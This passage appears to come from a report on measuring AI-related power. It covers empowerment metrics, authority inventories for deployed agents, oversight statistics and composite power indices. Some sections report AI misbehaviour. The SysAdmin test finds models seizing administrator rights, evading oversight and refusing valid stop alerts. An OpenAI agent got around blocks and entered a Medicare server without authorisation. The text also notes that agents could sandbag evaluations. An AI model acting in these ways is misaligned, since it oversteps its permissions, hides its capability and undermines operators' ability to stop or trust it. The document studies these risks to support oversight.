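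POWER has the same problem. If the only goal under consideration is to be switched off, the dead end scores highest. Turner and colleagues respond by swapping the rewards among the states in every possible way and counting how often each state scores higher than another. A state that offers a copy of everything another state offers, plus something more, scores higher at least as often as the other does. But the count treats every swapped version as equally likely, although they acknowledge that designers try to choose good goals.

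*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* rejects averaging over goals because the person it studies has one fixed set of preferences. That is reasonable for a person whose preferences are known, but a regulator assessing an AI agent may not know what the agent will want or what its users will ask it to do.

Scores also depend on how finely the analyst describes the world. If the agent with eight modes could also choose one of four colours for the machine's indicator light, its empowerment would rise from 3 bits to 5. Its goal-attainment score would do the same if the analyst listed every combination of mode and colour as a separate goal. Heitzig and Potham warn that some goals come in many more variations than others, and that a convenient but inaccurate model could lead to wishful thinking.

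### Control over things and power over people

Empowerment includes only effects the agent can perceive. An agent that can leave any of about a million different notes in a folder has 20 bits of empowerment, even if no one else ever opens the folder. An agent whose advice changed how a million people vote would gain no empowerment from this if it never learned the result.

Turner and colleagues say they don't yet know when agents that seek POWER would disempower others. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that they didn't study how one person affects another's power. Song and colleagues say their method misses influence over beliefs and decisions.

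*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* sets a useful test for measures of an AI system's power when the system acts only by advising someone. The measured power should be zero if the system's messages change nothing, and equal to that of an agent acting directly if the person always obeys. Dahl's measure M meets the first condition.

Another approach is to calculate how much of a person's power an agent could take away. Suppose a person can attain eight goals for certain, which gives them 3 bits of power. An agent that could permanently block four of the goals could cut this to 2 bits, and one that could make all eight fail half the time could cut it to 1 bit. As with the sentry's gun, being able to take away someone's options doesn't guarantee their obedience.

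Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a way to monitor users' power from logs. It needs the share of sessions in which users got what they wanted, P, and the average number of listed goals that a session met, intended or not. Dividing that average by the number of goals on the list gives q, the rate at which a goal would be met by chance. The result is a number of bits:

P log₂(P/q) + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(1 − q)]

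The formula gives a lower bound on how much outcomes reveal about users' goals. Suppose there are eight goals, users succeed 90% of the time, and a session meets 1.2 goals on average. Then P is 0.9, q is 1.2/8 = 0.15, and the result is 2.0 bits. If success later fell to 50% and the average to 0.8 goals, the result would fall to about 0.7 bits. The formula also gives a positive number for a system that reliably frustrates its users, so the analyst must check that P is above q. The analyst also needs a record of what each user wanted, which ordinary logs may not contain.

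### What a rough estimate would need

A practical test of an agent's power could measure a few probabilities directly, without a full model of the world. Evaluators would choose the outcomes and a time limit in advance, give the agent the permissions and budget it has in real use, and let people respond as they normally would. They would also need comparison runs in which the agent pursued something else, to see how often each outcome happens anyway. The invented results below are for an agent that had a week to act in a copy of a company's systems.

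| Outcome | Reached when the agent aimed for it | Reached otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Keep running past its end date | 95% | 5% |
| Change a published price | 80% | 10% |
| Get a chosen supplier approved | 60% | 55% |
| Copy a protected file | 20% | 0% |

With an exponent of 2, the goal-attainment score is log₂ 1.94, or 0.96 bits. The supplier accounts for almost a fifth of the sum inside the logarithm, although the agent raised the chance of approval by only five percentage points. Using the differences between the columns instead of the raw success rates gives 0.42 bits. This departs from Heitzig and Potham's definition but removes most of the effect of luck.

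Evaluators would need many runs to measure rare successes, and an agent that recognised the test could deliberately underperform, so a low score would be weak evidence of safety. The score also gives all four outcomes equal importance, because the axioms do not let it depend on the content of the goals. An evaluator who worries mainly about the protected file should report its 20% separately, since copying the file contributes only 0.04 to a sum of 1.94.

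## Authority and resources held by AI systems in use

To test an agent under realistic conditions, evaluators need a record of its permissions and budget. An *authority inventory* for one deployed system would list:

- the tools it can use, such as email or a web browser;
- the accounts it can log in to, and what it can change in each;
- the money it can spend, per payment and in total;
- the actions it takes without a person's approval;
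- how easily someone could reverse those actions;
- how many copies run at once;
- who can revoke its access, and how quickly.

### Two invented agents

A company uses one agent to buy supplies and another to pay refunds. The purchasing agent has wide permissions but close review, while the refund agent has narrow permissions but no review.

| | Purchasing agent | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Email, ordering, contracts, accounts, staff records | Order lookup, refunds |
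| Accounts | Administrator in four systems | One restricted account |
| Spending limit | $200,000 per order | $50 per refund |
| Actions without review | Reading only | All |
| Reversibility | Orders can be cancelled for a day | Refunds are rarely recovered |
| Copies | 2 | 1,000 |
| Who can revoke access | Purchasing manager, within minutes | Outside supplier, within four hours |

Each copy of the refund agent can pay 20 refunds an hour of up to $50 each, so the 1,000 copies could pay out 1,000 × 20 × $50 = $1 million an hour. An inventory that lists only tools and accounts would miss this and make the purchasing agent look far more powerful. If a fault made every copy pay the maximum and the supplier took four hours to stop them, the company would lose $4 million. A limit of $100,000 a day for all copies together would cut the loss to $100,000, so the inventory should state whether a limit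 applies to each copy or to the total.

The purchasing agent needs the manager's approval to spend anything. Its two copies submit 30 orders a day, worth up to $6 million. If the manager reads ten of them and approves the other 20 unread, the agent in effect decides how to spend up to $4 million a day. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the manager has formal authority over those 20 orders and the agent has real authority.

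### What agents are connected to

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. A language model sorted them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. The number of MCP servers (packages of tools) that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

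These figures measure what developers install, which may differ from what agents do. Stein had download data for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and counted each download as one use of every tool in the package. A popular package could therefore raise the share of action tools even if its users only read data with it. The data also exclude private tools that companies build for themselves.

Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Most action tools were for medium-stakes work, such as administering computer systems, but finance had more high-stakes tools than expected from the general pattern.

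A list of tools also becomes less informative as the tools become more general. By the end of the period, half of downloads were for general-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or run any code. An agent with a browser can check the weather, but it can also move money if it has the password to a bank account.

### How often people step in

Stein distinguishes an agent's *action space*, the set of actions its tools allow, from its autonomy, which depends on how people configure it. Stein cites a survey of organisations using agents in which 68% restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened.

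Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers agents in actual use, drawing on 998,481 individual uses of tools by customers' agents and on sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Tool calls from agents with at least one safeguard | 80% |
| Tool calls with a person involved in some way | 73% |
| Tool calls that appeared irreversible | 0.8% |
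| Claude Code sessions where the user approved all actions in advance | About 20% for new users, over 40% after 750 sessions |
| Claude Code turns that the user interrupted | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |

Claude classified the tool calls, and in checks it sometimes detected a person's involvement where there was none, so the 73% figure for human involvement is an upper bound. The sample also gives most weight to agents that make many small calls, such as programming agents that edit one file after another. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day takes eight irreversible actions daily.

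Anthropic found that people were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. The longest stretches of work without a person also grew. The 99.9th percentile length of a Claude Code turn rose from under 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes in the roughly three months to early January 2026, though the median was about 45 seconds.

Anthropic interprets the Claude Code figures as showing that people move from approving each action to letting the agent work and interrupting when something goes wrong as they gain experience. That is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more correction. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The interruption rate therefore mostly reflects help and impatience, and is a poor measure of how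 often people prevent harm.

Interruption rates from different products are hard to compare. Cursor, a programming tool, reports that in auto-review mode it interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats. Anthropic's figure measures how often the user interrupts the agent, and it is calculated per turn rather than per chat.

### Whether review changes anything

The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission. That rate alone doesn't show whether users reviewed the requests carefully. If 5% of an agent's requests are harmful, a reviewer who approves 97% of the harmless requests and 17% of the harmful ones approves 93% overall (0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 17%). That reviewer stops 83% of harmful requests, while one who clicks "yes" 93% of the time without reading stops only 7%.

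A company could tell these reviewers apart by planting harmful requests that it would block even if a reviewer approved them, and counting how many each reviewer refused. The inventory could then record the share of harmful requests that review stops, which is more useful than recording only that requests are reviewed.

### Power lent, held and sought

An inventory mostly records the power that a principal, the person or organisation an agent works for, has *lent* to the agent. Power *held* is what the agent could bring about in practice, with or without permission. Power *sought* is what the agent tries to gain beyond what its task requires.

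An AI agent can have a lot of one of these and little of another: access to resources, power of its own, and attempts to gain power. An agent that issues refunds for a company might be able to pay out $1 million an hour, but while it follows the company's policy, that power is the company's. An agent in a sealed test environment might try repeatedly to gain administrator rights and still hold almost no power over anything outside it.

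Power lent to an agent can also become hard to take back. The company can switch the agent off in four hours, but if it has dismissed the staff who used to handle refunds, it may need months to replace the agent. This dependence gives leverage to the supplier that runs the agent, but the agent itself has leverage only if it pursues an aim of its own.

### Why a test of power-seeking measures inclination

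In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) measured power-seeking by AI models. They put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and gave each one ten routine administration tasks in a row, such as creating a user with limited access. They ran this sequence ten times under each of four sets of instructions, for 2,800 tasks in all. They used another model to detect attempts to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist shutdown beyond what the task required. For example, a model might create the new user but also give itself permanent administrator access.

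The judging model flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with 40. Corrected for the judge's errors, the rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no other model exceeded 1.6%. Some of Gemini's rate may reflect confusion, because it often started the next task in the queue before anyone assigned it. The test can detect obvious cases, since the judge flagged all 40 runs in which the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power. It may miss subtle ones, because people checked only a sample of the tasks the judge did not flag.

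Every model had the same access to the same kind of computer, so the differences in score come from what the models tried to do. Grok 4 Fast, for example, scored zero with as much access as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving every model equal access is the right design for comparing inclinations, but it means the scores don't measure what any of these models can access when a company deploys it.

Assessing a deployed agent takes both its rate of power-seeking and the inventory of its authority and resources, because neither alone shows how often it would seek power and with what access. Suppose the refund agent sought power in 0.3% of its tasks and the purchasing agent in 5%. The refund agent's copies handle 20,000 refunds an hour, so they would make about 60 attempts an hour, each with one restricted account. The purchasing agent would make one or two attempts a day, but with administrator rights in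 four systems.

The definition of power-seeking affects the scores too. In some runs, Azarm and colleagues sent the model an alert with a valid security code, telling it to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, usually because it took them for an attack, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. The researchers counted these refusals separately, as resistance to a change of goal. Had they counted them as resistance to shutdown, both models would have scored far higher. The refusals matter for an inventory whatever their motive, because an operator who can only tell an agent to stop has less control than one who can cancel its passwords. The entry on revoking access should therefore specify which method the operator has.

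### When an agent reaches beyond its permissions

In June 2026, OpenAI researchers asked an internal model to research public spending on medicine. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the agent ran into repeated blocks, then gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It accessed non-public files and wrote files to the government's server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records.

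An inventory of the agent's permissions might have listed internet access for research, but it could not have listed write access to a Medicare server, because OpenAI had no authority to grant it. A more capable model can also reach more systems through the same internet connection, so an inventory can go out of date when a developer upgrades the model and changes nothing else.

The entry on revoking access would also have been wrong. OpenAI could stop its own agent, but its security team had documented the breach only by 12 August, almost eight weeks later, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. The agency that runs the portal did not know there was any access to revoke until OpenAI told it on 10 September.

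OpenAI says in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models accessed government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. The agent involved was not part of a public product and lacked the usual safeguards. An inventory that covered only released products would have left it out.

The breach was not an isolated case. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI named four Australian agencies whose systems its models had accessed. Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that the company had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity tied to its agents. The count doesn't measure how serious each incident was.

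A low score on a test like SysAdmin would not rule out such a breach, because the agent was looking for information it needed for its task. A better safeguard is to keep two lists, one of the systems the agent is permitted to use and one, drawn from its logs, of every system it has read or changed. Any system that is only on the second list is evidence that the agent holds more power than its principal gave it, but this check is useful only if someone does it promptly.

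### AI's share of a society's decisions

Inventories of individual agents would not show how far a society has handed its decisions to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people's work. If AI replaces that work, people could lose influence even if no AI system sought power. To detect this, the paper proposes indicators for each of the three areas. The second column below gives an assessment of whether each indicator could separate the influence of AI systems from that of their owners.

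| Indicator | Separates AI's influence from its owners'? |
|---|---|
| AI's share of economic output | No, because owners receive the income |
| Major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Partly, if records show who set the aims |
| Spending by AI without supervision | Partly, because it shows discretion within an owner's budget |
| Widely consumed content made mainly by AI | No, because a person may have chosen the message |
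| AI's role in law, policy and security | Partly, if records show what officials changed |

AI's share of output is the easiest of these to misread. Suppose a company replaces accountants who cost $100 million a year with agents that cost $20 million. AI's share of output rises, but the agents receive none of the $80 million saved, which goes to shareholders or customers. The accountants have lost economic power and the owners have probably gained it. Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to record AI's share separately from those of labour and capital. That would show how much work AI does, but not who controls the proceeds.

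An experiment could more directly separate the influence of an AI system's user from that of its model. Suppose a city uses an agent to decide 100 planning applications. Evaluators first change the council's instructions while keeping the same model, which alters 40 decisions. They then restore the instructions and substitute another developer's model, which alters 15. The council still has a good deal of control, since changing its instructions altered 40 decisions. But the 15 decisions that changed with the model depend on something in it that the council didn't choose. That could be a preference the developer trained into it, in which case the influence is the developer's, or a tendency that nobody intended. If hundreds of cities used the same model, the same tendency would affect all of them, even though each council set its own instructions.

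Researchers have already measured narrow versions of some of these indicators. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. The method detects only the labels that programming agents leave behind, so the true shares were probably higher. But these figures cover only one specialised kind of software, and people may still have decided what to build. The growth in servers that can make payments is relevant to unsupervised spending, but it doesn't measure how much money is spent through them.

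The political indicators are harder to interpret. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the complexity of legislation as a sign of whether people can still understand the laws they live under. Legislators wrote impenetrable statutes long before AI, so high complexity alone shows little about AI's influence. A sudden rise after a parliament began drafting with AI would be better evidence, but officials could also have used AI to write detailed rules they already wanted.

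## Combining measures into one index

A government that tracked compute, capabilities, voting rights, dependence and the authority of deployed agents would have dozens of figures, many of them conflicting. A *composite index* puts several indicators on a common scale, weights them and combines them into one score. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites a 2006 review of more than 160 such indices. The handbook also warns that building one depends more on the builder's craft than on agreed scientific rules.

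### Ten steps

The handbook recommends that the builder of an index:

1. define the concept and its parts;
2. choose indicators;
3. estimate missing values;
4. check how the indicators relate to one another;
5. put them on a common scale;
6. weight and combine them;
7. test how far the result depends on these choices;
8. break the score back down into its indicators;
9. compare the index with other measures;
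10. decide how to present it.

Missing values are a particular problem for an index of power because powerful actors can create them. If an analyst enters zero for a capability that a developer keeps secret, the developer looks weak. If the analyst enters the average of the other developers instead, a developer that is secretly ahead on that capability looks average.

The fourth step is to avoid counting the same thing several times. Suppose an index gives equal weight to compute owned, compute used, cloud spending and political access. The first three all rise with the size of a developer's computing operation, so size accounts for three-quarters of the score, even if the builder meant to balance size against political access.

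Scaling can also change the result. One common method, *min-max*, gives the lowest actor 0 and the highest 1:

scaled value = (x − min) ÷ (max − min)

The table applies this method to Epoch AI's estimates of the compute five developers used at the end of 2025, and compares the results with those from dividing each estimate by the largest one.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | Divided by the largest | Min-max |
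|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.35 | 0 |

Min-max gives SpaceXAI a score of zero, although it has more than a third as much compute as OpenAI. If the analyst added a sixth developer with 15,000 H100-equivalents, SpaceXAI's score would rise to 0.35 even though its compute had not changed. The OECD handbook warns that extreme values can become unintended benchmarks in this way.

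Neither column would change if all five developers doubled their compute. An index meant to track growth needs a fixed reference point, such as OpenAI's compute in 2025, so that a developer with twice that amount scores 2.

### Two ways to take an average

Suppose developer A scores 0.9 on compute and 0.2 on political access, and developer B scores 0.5 on both. The *arithmetic mean* adds the weighted scores, and the *geometric mean* multiplies them, using the weights as powers:

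arithmetic = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

geometric = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂

| Rule | A's score | B's score | Weight on compute above which A leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 0.55 | 0.50 | 43% |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 0.42 | 0.50 | 61% |

With the same data and weights, A leads on the arithmetic mean and B leads on the geometric mean. If the weight on compute is between 43% and 61%, the choice of mean determines which comes first.

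The two rules differ in how far a strength can make up for a weakness, which the handbook calls *compensability*. Under the arithmetic mean with equal weights, A gains 0.05 by raising either of its scores by 0.1. Under the geometric mean, A gains about 0.10 by raising its political access score by the same amount, but only 0.02 by raising its compute score.

The right rule depends on how the two resources produce power. Multiplying the scores makes sense when a developer needs both resources. Automating research, for example, takes both chips and a good model, and even the best model is useless without chips. Adding suits resources that can replace each other, such as paid lobbyists and a large public following. If a very high score on either measure would be dangerous by itself, neither adding nor multiplying is suitable, and the analyst should look at each developer's highest score, which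 is 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B.

A *sensitivity test* repeats the calculation with other defensible choices. Suppose experts think compute deserves a weight between 30% and 70% and disagree about which mean to use. If a program draws the weight at random from that range and picks the mean by coin toss, A leads in about 45% of trials (68% with the arithmetic mean and 23% with the geometric mean). If an index ranked A above B, that order would therefore reflect its builder's choice of weight and mean.

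An analyst can avoid averaging by comparing developers two at a time and counting the measures on which each does better. The handbook covers these methods, which come from voting theory, but they sometimes produce no ranking. Suppose three developers rank A, B, C on compute; B, C, A on political access; and C, A, B on cash. A then beats B on two of the three measures, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two.

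### The Composite Index of National Capability

Indices of national power have had the longest test. Researchers have used the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC, since the 1970s to explain wars. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* gives scores for every recognised state from 1816 to 2022, using six components:

- military spending;
- military personnel;
- energy consumption;
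- iron and steel production;
- urban population;
- total population.

The index converts each component into a share of the world total and takes the plain average of the six shares. A country with 20% of the world's military spending, 10% of its soldiers, 15% of its energy use, 5% of its steel, 3% of its city dwellers and 1% of its people would score 54 ÷ 6 = 9%. A country would score 100% only if it had the entire world total of all six components. The highest score on record is that of the United States in 1945, according to *cow_nmc*, a help page for the conflict-research software peacesciencer.

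The index has some of the faults that the handbook's steps are meant to catch. It counts city dwellers twice, in both the urban and total populations. Iron and steel made sense as a sign of industrial strength in 1900, but today the index leaves out advanced chips, even for a country that makes most of the world's supply.

An error in one component can also distort scores across the index. An early version of the data contained a typo that made Russia's armed forces in 2000 about fifteen times too large. Correcting that one number, out of about 72,000, cut Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05. The typo had also inflated the world total, which slightly lowered the score of every other country with an army.

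### Beckley's objection

The political scientist Michael Beckley argued in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that CINC and similar measures count a country's gross resources without subtracting those it uses to feed its people, police its territory and defend its borders. A country can't use those resources against others, so gross measures exaggerate the power of large, poor countries. China, for example, had a bigger economy than Britain in 1839 but lost the war that began that year.

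Beckley proposed multiplying a country's GDP, its total economic output, by its GDP per person:

power = GDP × (GDP ÷ population) = GDP² ÷ population

Suppose one country has a GDP of $2 trillion and a billion people, and another has a GDP of $1 trillion and 50 million people. GDP per person is $2,000 in the larger country and $20,000 in the smaller one, so the smaller country's score is five times as high. The formula ranks countries exactly as a geometric mean of GDP and GDP per person would, so it is in effect a two-part composite with equal weights. A huge economy can't fully make up for very low output per person.

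This is a crude way to subtract costs, because extra people who add nothing to output always lower the score. That is reasonable if they consume resources the state could have used elsewhere, but some of them could also serve as soldiers.

Beckley's objection also applies to counts of a developer's chips, since chips that serve customers are unavailable for research. But those customers bring in revenue, so the analyst can't simply subtract the chips from the total.

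### How well the measures explain wars and disputes

Beckley found that his measure predicted the outcomes of great powers' wars and disputes over two centuries more accurately than gross measures did. When he substituted it for the usual measure in recent studies, the statistical fit improved in most of them.

The standard way to compare two states with CINC is to divide one side's score by the two sides' combined total. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested this ratio on a wider set of conflicts and found it barely better than random guessing at predicting how militarised disputes, in which states threaten or use force, would end. They then used machine learning to combine the same underlying data more flexibly, and the resulting score did about ten times better. Much of CINC's failure therefore comes from how it combines the data.

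The choice of measure can reverse a finding. Carroll and Kenkel used their score to repeat an earlier study of power and the likelihood of conflict. Contrary to the original conclusion, they found that conflict was always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits had far more power than its opponent.

Their method would be hard to copy for AI developers. It is trained on a long record of disputes with known outcomes, but there have been only a few open contests between AI developers and governments, such as Anthropic's with the US Department of War. Without outcomes to learn from, someone building an index has to take the weights from theory or expert opinion. A score trained on military disputes also measures expected success in that kind of dispute, and it may not predict who would win an argument about tariffs.

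### Power that does not convert

Baldwin made a version of that last point against all general rankings of national power. Money is a good measure of wealth because its owner can exchange it for almost anything, but no resource plays that role for power. Nuclear weapons can deter a nuclear attack, but they were of little use to the United States when North Korea seized the USS *Pueblo*, an American spy ship, in 1968. Baldwin argued that an analyst must say what a resource would be used to get, and from whom, before calling it a source of power.

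Countries can convert military strength into economic influence by linking issues. For example, a state that protects an ally can ask for better trade terms in return. The rate of conversion depends on the ally, the request and how much the ally fears being abandoned, but an index with a single set of weights applies the same rate everywhere.

AI developers' resources also vary in how easily they convert into other kinds of influence. A developer with spare chips can rent them out within weeks and spend the money on almost anything. A lead in finding software flaws might impress a defence ministry but do nothing to persuade a competition court. If an index adds the two, its users can't tell which kind of influence a high-scoring developer has.

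### The AI Power Disparity Index

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, tried to design a composite that takes Baldwin's criticism seriously. Their index starts from pairs of actors. For each pair, it describes A's power over B separately from B's power over A, with six entries in each direction:

(bases, means, scope, degree, cost to A, cost to B)

The first four are Dahl's dimensions, with "degree" replacing his word "amount". The two costs come from Harsanyi. The number of actors subject to A's power, which they call its *domain*, needs no separate entry because it is already reflected in the number of pairs.

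The design begins with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. A company's power over a university, for example, might rest on money and compute (the bases). The company could use these to hire researchers, fund projects or grant access to its best models (the means), and so influence which topics the university studies (the scope). The degree of power is how much more likely the university becomes to choose a topic the company favours. The university also has power over the company, because it trains the company's future staff and helps to shape peer review and scientific priorities.

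Four groups form 12 one-way relationships, which need 72 entries. The groups are also broad. The technology sector includes both start-ups and the world's largest companies, so one company could take over all its rivals while the sector's power over government stayed the same. Kim and colleagues suggest that the final index could split the sector into about ten separate actors. With ten companies and the other three groups, the index would need 156 relationships and 936 entries.

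Even that count is too low, because each response needs its own degree, and one relationship could involve dozens of responses.

The entry for B's cost also needs a clearer definition. Kim and colleagues describe it in one place as the cost to B of complying and in another as the cost of refusing. A high cost of refusing strengthens A's power, as Harsanyi argued, but a high cost of complying weakens it.

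Kim and colleagues chose to measure the power of the four groups that shape algorithms and leave out the power of the algorithms themselves. An AI system that pursued an aim nobody gave it would therefore appear in the index only through its effects on those groups.

### Asking the experts

Kim and colleagues recommend choosing the indicators with a variation of the *Delphi method*, which collects expert opinions in several anonymous rounds. In the first round, participants would discuss whether the index is feasible and what it should capture. In later rounds, they would consider which actors and dimensions to include, where to find data, how to handle gaps in the data, and whether scores for different relationships are comparable. After each round, organisers would summarise the answers and the support for each idea, and participants could revise their views. The process would end when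 the answers stopped changing.

Anonymity matters because the experts have power over one another. In an open meeting, a charity's representative might hesitate to contradict someone from a company that funds the charity. The organisers would find their first participants through their own contacts, then recruit others to correct imbalances, such as too many people from large companies.

The method can show that participants agree, but not that they are right. Anonymous participants also still have their own interests. OpenAI gave the British competition authority two very different accounts of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI, and a company could be just as strategic in advising on how to measure its own power.

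The published design includes no scores. Kim and colleagues carried out only the first of the handbook's ten steps, the theoretical framework, and left the expert rounds and data collection for later. No completed version appears to have followed by December 2026. Kim and colleagues judge that the technology sector is gaining power over the other groups, but their evidence is falling hardware costs, growing private investment and the spread of capable models, which they acknowledge are changes in the bases of power.

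### What the other AI indices measure

The AI Pluralism Index has scores, but they measure how developers govern their AI rather than how much power they hold. Mushkani's *Measuring What Matters* defines pluralism as the degree to which the people an AI system affects can shape its aims, data, safeguards and use. The index has four equally weighted pillars: participation, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability. It gives credit only for practices with public evidence. For example, a consultation counts if the developer publishes what it did with the responses, but a general feedback form doesn't.

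Much of the evidence is missing, so the index calculates each score in three ways. The *evidence* score treats unknown practices as absent, the *known-only* score leaves them out, and the *optimistic* score treats them as present. In the pilot, OpenAI had the highest known-only score, 0.32, with evidence on about 40% of the indicators. Anthropic scored 0.20, with evidence on about 28%. If each company's evidence were spread evenly across the pillars, the three methods would give these results:

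| Developer | Evidence | Known-only | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.78 |

The ranking reverses in the last column, so the pilot can't establish which company is more open to outside influence.

Mushkani recommends the evidence score to buyers of AI, which makes sense because it gives developers a reason to publish more. In an index of power, the same rule would let a developer that wanted to look weak do so by publishing less.

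The pilot's other results confirm that pluralism is different from power. UNICEF's Office of Innovation scored about 0.14 for pluralism, much the same as Meta and Alibaba Cloud. A developer that really let outsiders shape its decisions would score high because it had given up some control.

Stanford University's AI Index scores countries with its Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which measures how active a country is in AI across eight pillars: research and development, responsible AI, the economy, education, diversity, policy and governance, public opinion, and infrastructure. A country's score could rise because it educated more specialists or became more enthusiastic about AI, even if it gained no means of influencing other countries. The score also combines a country's companies with its government, so it can't show whether the government could make those companies do anything.

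| Index | Who receives a score | What a high score indicates | Published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Power Disparity Index | Each group in relation to each other group | Ability to change the other group's behaviour | None |
| AI Pluralism Index | Developers and their systems | Public evidence that outsiders can influence the developer | A pilot with data from 2025 |
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool | Countries | Broad activity in AI | Yearly |

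### One number or a profile

The best argument for a single number is that people notice it. Kim and colleagues point to the Human Development Index, which combines health, education and living standards and helped to widen economic debate beyond income. They also cite the Foundation Model Transparency Index, after which developers became more open on average. Their third example, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is less relevant because it combines shares of one quantity, so it doesn't require weighting different kinds of power, such as compute and political connections, against each other.

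An index can also reveal a trend that is too small to detect in any one indicator. Suppose ten indicators of a company's power each rise by 3 points a year, and each has a typical measurement error of 5 points. The rise in any one indicator would be hard to distinguish from error. If the errors are independent, the average of the ten has a typical error of 5 ÷ √10 ≈ 1.6 points, so a 3-point rise would be much easier to detect.

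Averaging can hide important changes. If a company's compute score falls from 0.8 to 0.5 while its political access score rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the arithmetic mean of the two scores stays at 0.5. A regulator who watched only the mean would miss that the company's political access score had more than doubled.

The OECD handbook describes a long-running dispute between *aggregators*, who value a single summary figure, and *non-aggregators*, who would stop at a good set of indicators because they consider the weights arbitrary. Non-aggregators have the better case on power, since Baldwin's objection applies to any choice of weights: if compute can't be converted into political access at a steady rate, no weights are correct. The history of CINC is also discouraging, because researchers relied on it for decades before Carroll and Kenkel found that its standard ratio could barely predict disputes.

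A *profile*, which reports each measure separately, avoids these problems but makes it easier to pick evidence selectively. A company's critics can quote its share of compute, while its defenders quote its lack of profit. Fixing a composite's components and weights in advance limits this, but only until someone publishes a rival composite with different weights. *Economic capability 2035*, from Australia's Lowy Institute, shows how much freedom builders have in choosing weights. The institute uses a forecast of Beckley's formula as one indicator in its index of national power and gives it a weight of 0.83%, although Beckley offered the formula as a measure of power in its own right. A country that rose from 0 to 100 on that indicator would gain less than one point in the index.

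Kim and colleagues would publish a power profile for each actor, a set of numbers for each relationship and a written report. They warn that the dimensions may not be comparable, though they don't rule out combining the numbers. They don't treat zero disparity as the goal, since a government should have more power than a company to make regulations. A single disparity score would fall if companies gained as much say over the law as elected officials, and a reader who saw only that score might mistake the drop for progress.

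## Choosing measures for monitoring concentration

A public body that wanted to watch for power concentrating through AI (a *monitor*) couldn't track everything, so it would have to choose. As with any measure of power, the data must be obtainable and the score hard to game. Monitoring adds two requirements:

- *Early warning.* The measure should change while other people can still reverse the shift in power. Stead and Hobbs call power entrenched when it reinforces itself and nobody can meaningfully contest it.
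- *A link to action.* A change should point to something an authority can do, such as ordering tests or requiring a second supplier.

The ratings below are judgements, each with its main reason.

| Measure | Early warning | Obtainable data | Resistance to gaming | Link to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market share and revenue | Poor: sales follow capability | Good: companies publish accounts | Fair: bookkeeping can shift totals | Good: competition law uses them |
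| Compute used | Fair: rises before sales do | Fair: estimates have wide margins | Fair: chips are bulky, but their use is easy to relabel | Good: states can restrict chips |
| Capability lead, with internal models | Good: comes before most other gains | Poor: only developers have the results | Poor: developers choose what to show | Fair: can justify tests or delay |
| Removal test | Good: detects dependence as it forms | Fair: needs confidential contracts | Fair: both sides may misstate losses | Good: points to a missing substitute |
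| Voting power | Fair: shows who could take control | Good for listed companies | Fair: side agreements can stay secret | Good: charters can change |
| Record of disputes | Poor: arrives after the decision | Poor: needs private documents | Poor: people give way in advance | Fair: courts act case by case |
| Scores for an agent's power | Fair: possible before release | Fair: needs many test runs | Poor: an agent can underperform | Fair: can justify holding it back |
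| Authority inventory | Good: permission comes before reliance | Fair: operators hold the logs | Fair: logs can expose false entries | Good: operators can revoke access |
| Composite index | Poor: averages hide changes | Poor: needs all the other data | Fair: no single input decides it | Poor: a fall has many possible causes |

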